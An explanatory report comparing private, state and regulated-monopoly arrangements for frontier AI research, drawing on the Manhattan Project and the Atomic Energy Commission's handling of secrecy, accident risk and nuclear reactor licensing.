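# Public, private and regulated-monopoly models for organizing frontier AI research

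## Three ways to organize frontier AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of private companies do most of the research that produces them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, with several Chinese companies not far behind. These companies own the models, choose what to build next and mostly decide when the public can use the results. A government could instead take over the work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb during the Second World War, or it could leave the companies in private hands and regulate them closely, as it does with many electricity suppliers.

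The choice became a political issue in 2026. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in June, in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*, that Senator Sanders wanted the public to own half of companies such as OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported public equity in principle but not at 50 percent, and President Trump spoke of a partnership through which Americans would share in the companies' success. In Singapore, Khanna (2026) argued in *Who should own AI?* that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player, responding to two economists who had proposed nationalizing parts of the industry. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control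 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

These people were partly arguing about different things. Sanders's plan was mainly about who gets the money. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in December. Those bills were about danger, and each would let the government block a hazardous model. Neither a public shareholding nor a power to block releases would by itself achieve both aims.

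### How companies make a frontier model

A company makes a model in a training run. Its engineers gather a large body of text, images and computer code, and thousands of specialized chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts that material well. Further training makes the model useful for answering questions and carrying out tasks. The chips' processing work is called "compute" and is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 operations and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold rise. The largest runs take months and tie up much of a company's computing power. They also depend on skilled staff, some of whose methods are never published. The finished weights are a computer file,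 and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the run. After testing, the company may release the model, usually by letting customers send requests to servers it controls while it keeps the weights secret. A model whose weights are published for anyone to download and run is called an open-weight model. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

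### Three models and four powers

Under the private model, companies own the research and decide its direction, subject to general law such as contract, liability and competition law. Under the state model, the government owns or directs the research, through its own staff or contractors. A regulated monopoly is a privately owned firm that the state protects from competition in exchange for public control of its prices, profits or conduct.

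Regulated monopolies were once far more common than the modern examples of power and water suggest. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railroads, telegraphs, banks, grain elevators and slaughterhouses among the businesses that public utility law has covered. These businesses had overlapping similarities but no fixed set of defining features. They tended to supply a service that many other activities needed, and something usually limited competition among them. One firm might serve the whole market most efficiently (a natural monopoly), the service might grow more valuable as more people used it (a network effect), or customers might find it hard to switch. The aims of regulation included ensuring reliable service, fair prices, equal treatment of similar customers and wide access, and preventing destructive competition.

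Frontier AI only partly fits this description. Many businesses already use it as an input, and the cost of training keeps most firms out. But several companies still compete hard, so a legislature that wanted a monopoly would probably have to create one. Sitaraman's list of aims also doesn't include stopping a firm from releasing something dangerous. The closest aim is preventing destructive competition, which might slow a race between developers, but a duty to prevent catastrophic harm would need its own legal basis.

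Each model combines four powers that the law can also assign separately. Ownership is the right to take the profits and sell the asset. Funding is the power to pay for the work and to threaten to stop paying. Day-to-day direction is the power to choose experiments, staff and schedule. The right to block a release is a veto over publication, sale or use. Belfield calls one version of this veto "release gate regulation", in which a regulator decides whether to authorize a high-risk AI model based on independent tests.

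A government can have some control over an AI company without owning it. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, citing a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic owned the model, had directed its development and had judged it ready for release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* centers on this episode. Officials took no shares and ran no laboratory, and the right to stop a model did not let them make the company study a hazard or build a safer version. A government can also own part of a company without running it. The Trump administration took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Intel's managers still run the company. According to The Cairo Review, China's government steers private laboratories through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power, and so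 has less need to own them.

Several mixed forms have a long record. In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns and funds the site while a company or university hires the staff and runs it, as the University of California did at Los Alamos. State-constrained research takes place outside government but under government limits on publication, export or use. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts how, in the early 1990s, American software companies had to weaken the encryption in products they exported. A legislature can also charter a company, writing its purpose and privileges into law, as Congress did in 1962 for Comsat, a satellite communications company.

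The usual division of powers runs as follows, though individual statutes and contracts depart from it.

| Arrangement | Owner | Source of funds | Day-to-day direction | Right to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private model | Shareholders | Investors and customers | Company managers | The company, within general law |
| State model | Government, in most cases | Taxpayers | Officials or contractors | Government |
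| Regulated monopoly | Shareholders | Customers, often at controlled prices | Company managers, within a regulator's limits | The company, plus the regulator where statute allows |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Government | Taxpayers | The contractor, on a program that officials approve | Government |
| State-constrained research | Company or university | Private money or public grants | The researchers | Government, for the restricted subject |
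| Company chartered by statute | Shareholders, the state or both | Investors, customers or the state | Managers under a board that statute shapes | Whoever the charter names |

### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

The division of powers matters for its effects, and four of them bear most directly on AI: secrecy, diffusion, safety investment and accountability.

Secrecy is the deliberate withholding of knowledge from outsiders, and sometimes from colleagues. Classification orders, refused publications and rules about who may talk to whom show only that an organization intends to keep secrets, since spies and departing employees can defeat the strictest rules. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they disagree about secrecy. Toby Ord documented how Soviet spying undermined the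 Manhattan Project's security. Zaidi and Dafoe raised a different objection, that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberation.

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, tools or capability beyond the organization that produced them. The most informative measure is often how long a second organization took to do the same thing. Publications, licenses, exports and staff moves help explain that interval. Low secrecy does not guarantee high diffusion, because a patent discloses an invention while restricting its use, and a published training method is of little help to someone without the chips to use it. Diffusion can be beneficial or harmful, since an open-weight model is as available to a criminal as to a hospital that adapts it for its own purposes.

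Safety investment is the money, staff, time or output that an organization gives up to prevent harm. Budgets and headcounts capture some of it, but delays and shutdowns that cost the organization income are better evidence because they are harder to fake. Accident counts are a poor substitute because severe accidents are rare, and even a careless operator may go decades without one. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, more safety investment can actually raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

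Accountability is the ability of people outside an organization to learn what it does, judge it and impose consequences. Inspection reports and sworn testimony are evidence that outsiders could learn something, while fines, withdrawn licenses, budget cuts and dismissals are evidence that they could act on it. Government control does not guarantee accountability. In the Fable 5 affair, the government gave no specifics about the flaw it had cited, and The Cairo Review found that it was still unclear afterwards who had the authority to restrict or delay a model.

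### What seven historical cases can prove

Forecasts of how the three models would perform for AI rest largely on judgment. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a lightly regulated private industry with a US government project. They rated the risk of misuse high and the risk of war medium under private development, and the risk of misuse low and the risk of war high under the government project. They rated the risk of losing control of the AI high under both. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development. Belfield was more hopeful about state involvement, and argued that a joint project of allied governments and companies could be safer and more legitimate than either a corporate or a purely national one. No existing frontier AI project can settle that disagreement,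 but the records of older technologies show what organizations did under comparable arrangements.

Seven cases, most of them American, cover the range of models. The state ran the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, belonged to a regulated monopoly. The state constrained cryptography and chartered a company for satellite communications. The other two cases deserve the most weight on the narrow question of ownership, because each involves different owners working with roughly the same technology. Public bodies and investor-owned companies have both run nuclear power plants, and a public consortium and a private firm sequenced the human genome at the same time.

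Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, selected nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance, and because the four differed enough to offer different lessons. Both reasons also apply to the seven cases, but they do not make the selection a fair sample.

A lecture on the comparative method from MIT OpenCourseWare gives as its "golden rule" that researchers should not choose cases by the outcome they want to explain. Its example is a nurse who sees four sick students, learns that all of them ate coleslaw, and suspects the coleslaw. She never sees the students who ate it and stayed well, so she cannot be sure it was the cause. Anyone who studies the Manhattan Project because it produced a bomb, or Bell Labs because it produced the transistor, departs from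 this rule. Fewer historians study secret state projects that came to nothing or protected monopolies that invented little. Ebbinghaus adds in *When less is more* that history and politics have filtered the pool of possible cases before any researcher chooses from it.

With only seven cases, there are also more possible explanations than observations. Los Alamos worked in wartime for a single customer, Bell Labs had decades of steady telephone income, and the genome teams raced each other in peacetime. If one of these organizations kept more secrets than another, the owner may be the reason, but so may the war or the lack of competitors, and comparing seven cases cannot fully separate these explanations. Nor can anyone observe how Los Alamos would have performed under a private company. Hatz notes that Ord made this point about missing counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that the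 surviving historical record may be biased.

AI also differs from the older technologies. Private industry dominates it, whereas states controlled early nuclear research, and there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Software seems harder to control than uranium, but AI also depends on hardware that often has few suppliers. Belfield found that many steps in the AI hardware supply chain had only one to three companies, while each item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Vermeer concluded that no earlier technology is a perfect analogue and that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. The nuclear precedent becomes more relevant if dangerous AI stays expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If AI becomes dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering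 is the closer comparison.

A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. For example, one public owner that neglected safety disproves the claim that public ownership guarantees safety. Estimating how often public owners neglect safety would take a far larger sample.

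## The Manhattan Project as a secret state project

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Contractors ran the laboratories and plants that did most of the work. People still want to imitate the project because of its speed, and in November 2024 a US commission recommended a similar program for AI, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*.

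The science behind the bomb was public at first. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission, and published the finding almost immediately. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The most direct route to a bomb was uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Separating it from the common form, uranium-238, is very hard because the two are chemically identical. The other possible fuel was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can extract plutonium more easily, but a plutonium bomb needs a difficult technique called implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides at once.

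### Army command and private contractors

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Little happened for three years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the government's spending in that period at $15 million. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed away an important British report on the bomb without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

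Roosevelt approved building an atomic bomb in January 1942, according to the National Park Service's chronology. In June the Army Corps of Engineers founded the Manhattan District to build it, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. The Army got the job because the work needed security and enormous factories, and the Corps knew construction, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces the Department of Energy's history. The government used eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, to acquire land for three main sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs.

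The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. It had made gunpowder in the First World War, and critics had accused it of profiteering. Atomic Archive recounts that Groves hired DuPont for one dollar above its costs. DuPont also offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. These terms removed the profit motive, but DuPont still had to work quickly. It had to scale up an experimental Chicago reactor by a factor of thousands, and the Nuclear Museum notes that there was no time for rigorous testing or a long-term pilot plant.

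Ord put the total cost of the American effort at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, equal to nine days of American war spending. In 1944, the peak year, the project used about 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 80 percent of the money and Los Alamos for 4 percent. Groves paid for several ways of separating uranium and for both kinds of bomb at the same time, because nobody knew which would work. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

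The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by the end of the war, far more than the peak because so many quit or lost their jobs. Turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20 percent a month. The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later, almost three years after Groves took charge.

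### What secrecy stopped and what got out

Scientists began keeping secrets before the government required it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. But he couldn't persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which published its results on the chain reaction in the spring of 1939. Ord thought keeping the graphite finding secret probably mattered, because German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and so depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. He had some doubt, however, because Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

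Groves turned this informal restraint into a system called compartmentalization. Each person learned only what the job required, and many workers first found out what they had been making when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer argued that the bomb's designers had to be able to discuss each other's problems, so cleared scientists there could attend a weekly colloquium on the whole design. In return they accepted an isolated site, censored mail and restricted travel. They still could not talk freely with the other sites, which made the work less safe. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that Oak Ridge's staff knew so little about their product that they stored it in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction, until visitors from Los Alamos explained the danger.

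The secrecy did not stop Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944, gave the Soviets detailed documents about implosion. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, described the implosion bomb to them that October. Stricter compartmentalization would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because implosion was part of his work. Espionage had already helped the Soviet program in 1943 by correcting a basic mistake. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors that mixed uranium evenly with the material that slows neutrons, and they had calculated that these needed enriched uranium. Reports that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium led them almost immediately to a better layout, with separate lumps of uranium arranged in a lattice.

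The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Ord, estimates usually put the time saved by espionage at one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favored two, mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb and would otherwise have found out in August 1945. These estimates are educated guesses about how the Soviet program would have gone without spies. Raw material also limited the pace. Igor Kurchatov, who led the program, said that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. Knowledge alone did not produce a quick bomb for Britain either. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a weapon until 1952, partly because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off most American cooperation.

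The Army also deliberately published a good deal about the project. Groves expected scientists to scatter after the war and take their knowledge with them, so he commissioned an official account from the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium separation, reactor construction and plutonium production, but left out implosion and some other technical details. Scientists could now discuss anything in the report, and Groves could threaten them with prosecution if they disclosed more.

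The Smyth Report substantially helped most countries. The Soviets already had much of the information and used the report mainly to check what their spies had told them, but they learned something new from an editing mistake. The first version included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important. The largest disclosure was the explosion at Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb was possible. The Soviet government expanded its program immediately afterward.

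### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in Oppenheimer's study group, noticed that a bomb would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy from that fusion could spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the idea to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research at Chicago. They decided to continue work on the bomb while physicists calculated the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen.

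The fullest version of the argument is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has released as LA-602. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses. The air would gain energy mainly from fusing nitrogen nuclei and lose it mainly through radiation, which electrons give off as they move past nuclei and which escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures, looking for an ignition point at which the gains would equal the losses.

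Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the project's physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Their most pessimistic calculation assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction and that all the energy released stayed nearby to heat the air. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains. The physicists found it disquieting that the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrank at very high temperatures. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures. Even then, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy, which would quench the reaction within a short distance.

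LA-602 dates from 1946, after the first three atomic explosions, so the decision to test rested on earlier and less complete work. In the report's conclusion, the physicists called further research highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number, since LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Bethe considered the physical argument definitive and suggested that Compton had made up the figure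 "off the top of his head".

The physicists took the danger seriously and, as far as anyone can tell, got the right answer. Ord objected to how they checked it, because secrecy ruled out external review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. Los Alamos scientists could make serious mistakes in this kind of physics. In 1954 they predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

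### Radiation, accidents and fallout

The project also ran a large radiation protection program. Its doctors and physicists monitored workers with film badges and used a limit of 0.1 roentgen a day, taken from prewar practice with X-rays and radium. Someone who received that dose every working day for a year would receive several times today's American limit for radiation workers. Some of the research behind the program was abusive. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it, and told almost none of them what it was. Construction work was the more common danger. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein wrote that construction workers were usually at greater risk than anyone else, from accidents such as being run over by a cement truck.

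Two well-known deaths at Los Alamos came from experiments testing how close a plutonium core was to a chain reaction. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a core to reflect neutrons back into it when he dropped one onto it. The core began a brief chain reaction, and he died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin, who knew what had killed Daghlian, was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a reflecting shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and he died nine days later. Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so wartime urgency does not explain them well. The laboratory switched to remote-controlled equipment only after the second death.

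Groves knew that the Trinity test might harm people outside the project. Two project scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, predicted that radioactive dust could fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation. When the doctors presented their safety plans, Groves asked whether one of them was a propagandist for William Randolph Hearst, who owned sensational newspapers. He still allowed the monitoring to go ahead and told New Mexico's governor that an evacuation might be necessary, according to the Nuclear Museum, but nobody warned the residents. By late June the medical staff could no longer count on the weather they had asked for, because their superiors wanted to detonate the bomb as soon as possible.

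Fallout from the Trinity test was heavy beyond the test site. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, the Army's survey missed several ranch families, who received significant exposures over the next two weeks. Cattle lost hair and suffered burns. On the day of the test, one monitor noted that the rising radiation count might require an immediate evacuation, but then decided against it. A few days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially "very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. The Army's cover story was that an ammunition magazine had exploded. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) combined test data with historical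 weather records and found that Trinity's fallout had reached 46 states within ten days.

The Manhattan Project treated the risk of igniting the atmosphere more cautiously than the risk of fallout harming ranchers. Physicists studied ignition until they believed it was impossible, and Compton at least claimed that he would have stopped the tests over a tiny chance of it. Officials had a credible forecast of harm from fallout, but they prepared to measure the fallout and went ahead. Ignition would have killed everyone on the project and defeated the purpose of the bomb, while fallout threatened a small number of people who did not know about the test and could not object.

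### Who could have stopped it?

Congress had the constitutional power to refuse the money, but for most of the project it didn't know what it was paying for. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early funding came from money the president could spend at his own discretion. Bush estimated the cost at $400 million, but the eventual total was about $2 billion. Wellerstein (2013) argued in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* that secrecy hid the overrun.

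Some members of Congress noticed that a large, unexplained project was using scarce labor and materials. Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in the war effort, dropped his inquiry at the request of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House, then relented. Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June. The legislators they briefed were to approve the money and keep other members quiet. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

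Roosevelt also reserved policy questions about the weapon for a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the physicists not to consider or suggest policy ideas. Ord called this a large mistake because the scientists had thought more about the long-term dangers than the politicians had.

The project lost its original purpose before the bomb was ready, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found in late 1944 that Germany was far from having a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British, saw no more reason to stay and left around the end of the year. Officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why. His is the only well-documented case of a scientist leaving the project for reasons of conscience after learning that Germany had no bomb.

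Nobody in authority seriously considered stopping the project. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, and planners could argue that it would prevent an invasion that would kill far more people. Some officials also wanted to impress the Soviet Union or end the war before it could claim a share in the occupation of Japan. The project's cost also mattered. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. According to monthly figures from the official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce, the project spent about $411 million between January and July 1945, slightly more than Bush had expected the entire bomb to cost.

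Scientists at the University of Chicago made the most organized attempt to change course. In June 1945 a group under the physicist James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* lists the predictions in the group's Franck Report: an arms race, rising international tension, great difficulty in controlling the weapon and damage to America's moral authority. A panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence considered whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender, and reluctantly concluded that it would not.

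On 17 July, the day after Trinity, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to consider the risk of an arms race. The petition never reached him. By Ord's account, its main result was that Groves took action against Szilard and fired many of the signers. The scientists understood the dangers accurately, but they could not legally reach the public or Congress.

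### Wellerstein's objection and the case for wartime speed

Wellerstein concluded that the project is a bad model for public research. Secrecy allowed its costs to multiply and its purpose to shift from deterring Germany to bombing Japanese cities, with little discussion of either change. Only a handful of people considered the long-term consequences, late and in a hurry, so the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy. Many officials believed there was a single atomic "secret" that they could keep. Wellerstein pointed out that the project had been kept secret from Congress and the public but not from Stalin, and that even the Axis powers remained ignorant of it in large part because their spying in America was weak. He would accept another Manhattan Project only in response to a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb.

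Defenders of the project reply that in 1942 there was such a threat. Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and nobody outside knew how badly its program was going. Ord agreed that racing Germany was reasonable given the information available, although Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. The official history on Atomic Archive describes secrecy as "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions without regard for peacetime politics. As long as the White House supported him, he had money and could give the work his full attention. A legislature that demanded a justification for each duplicate plant might well have cut some, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones to keep.

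This is a strong defense of central command and a generous budget, but a weaker defense of secrecy. The uranium committee had also worked in secret, and it lost months because Briggs kept the British report from his own scientists. The changes in 1942 were the president's commitment, the money and the choice of Groves. Apollo's spending later peaked at a similar share of the American economy. Its goal, budget and failures were public, and it landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed doing so. Apollo shows that Congress will openly fund a very large technical project when it accepts the purpose. But Apollo had no wartime enemy to mislead, so the comparison doesn't settle how much secrecy the bomb needed.

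Martin and Halina add that the project's speed depended on unusual conditions. Physicists had worked out most of the basic science before 1942, and the goal was clear enough that everyone at Trinity knew whether they had succeeded. Exceptionally talented refugees had come to the United States from Europe, and fear of Hitler kept them at work. Even if those conditions justified Army control during the war, they don't explain why the Army kept the bomb program for more than a year after Japan's surrender, until a civilian commission took over in January 1947.

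## The Atomic Energy Commission as owner, promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body that took over the bomb program from the Army. For 28 years the AEC developed and produced the country's nuclear weapons. From 1954 it also had to encourage a private nuclear power industry and ensure its safety.

### Government ownership and "born secret" information

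Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, ran the AEC. By law it owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb) and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, but contractors did most of the AEC's work. General Electric operated Hanford, Union Carbide operated Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees and its contractors had about 135,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). Walker was a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later replaced the AEC as safety regulator.

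The 1946 Act also created a category of secret called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if its author works outside government and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Officials dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, and no appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

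Congress supervised the AEC through a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. It was the only joint committee that could consider legislation and recommend it to Congress, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". By the early 1960s the committee also authorized the AEC's whole budget. The Joint Committee had unusual power to hold the AEC to account, because the AEC could not turn to another committee for support, as agencies often can. But the committee's leading members, such as Representative Chet Holifield of California, were enthusiastic about nuclear power and often complained that the AEC's safety procedures were holding the industry back.

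### Private reactors and the liability cap

Companies told Congress in 1953 that they could not develop nuclear power without easier access to technical information. Officials also feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and let private firms build and own reactors under AEC licenses, although the government still owned the fuel. The AEC offered the firms subsidies, research in its laboratories and free use of the fuel for seven years.

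A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a separate license to run it. To get the permit, it only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, so construction could start before engineers had settled every question. Besides its weapons work, the AEC now had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety.

Utilities were interested but wary, partly because an accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more cover. Congress responded that August with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. If damages exceeded the cap, victims would have to ask Congress for the rest. *A Short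 History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the $500 million as rather arbitrary. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's sponsors, chose the figure to avoid giving the industry a "blank check".

The cap reduced what a reactor's owners could lose through carelessness, but the same Act also strengthened safety review. After a dispute over a reactor near Detroit, Anderson had added clauses that required the AEC to hold public hearings on every reactor application and to publish the findings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The AEC disliked these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance.

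### A permit for Detroit

The dispute began in January 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder can produce more fuel than it consumes by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium, but engineers had much less experience with breeders than with reactors cooled by ordinary water. The advisory committee concluded that there was not enough information to show that the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

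The AEC refused to give this report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had already accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a conditional permit. During the discussion, Commissioner Harold Vance said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," explaining that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important program.

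Vance's remark is unusually direct evidence that the dual mandate affected a safety decision, because he was a commissioner and gave the promotional goal as the reason for departing from normal practice. The AEC could still have refused an operating license, and the company had agreed to run tests to answer the committee's questions. The reactor eventually opened. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, without a dangerous release of radiation.

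### The accident study that stayed in draft

While Congress was considering Price-Anderson, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a study known as WASH-740. In the worst case they considered, an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the liability cap. They guessed that the yearly chance of a major accident at any one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

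Holifield asked for an update in 1964, before Congress decided whether to renew the Act. In Brookhaven's new worst case, the reactor was at least five times as large, its core melted, all its safety systems failed and its containment building had a large hole in it. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths, after which the scientists stopped estimating casualties. They put the damage at $17 billion and thought the contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

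Clifford Beck, who led the project for the AEC, hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would offset these numbers. He commissioned an estimate from the Planning Research Corporation, which had records covering about 1,500 reactor-years of operation. Its analysts could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor per year. Even at one in 500, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years. The analysts believed the true risk was much smaller, but the record was too short to prove it.

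The AEC had a political problem whichever assumptions it used. A worst-case estimate would help opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry. If the scientists assumed that the containment would hold, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that Congress might see no need for government insurance. Commissioner John Palfrey told his colleagues that they were already in an awkward position, because they were considering reactors in cities on the grounds that the risk was low, while asking Congress to protect companies that would not accept the same risk. He thought hiding the study would make this look worse.

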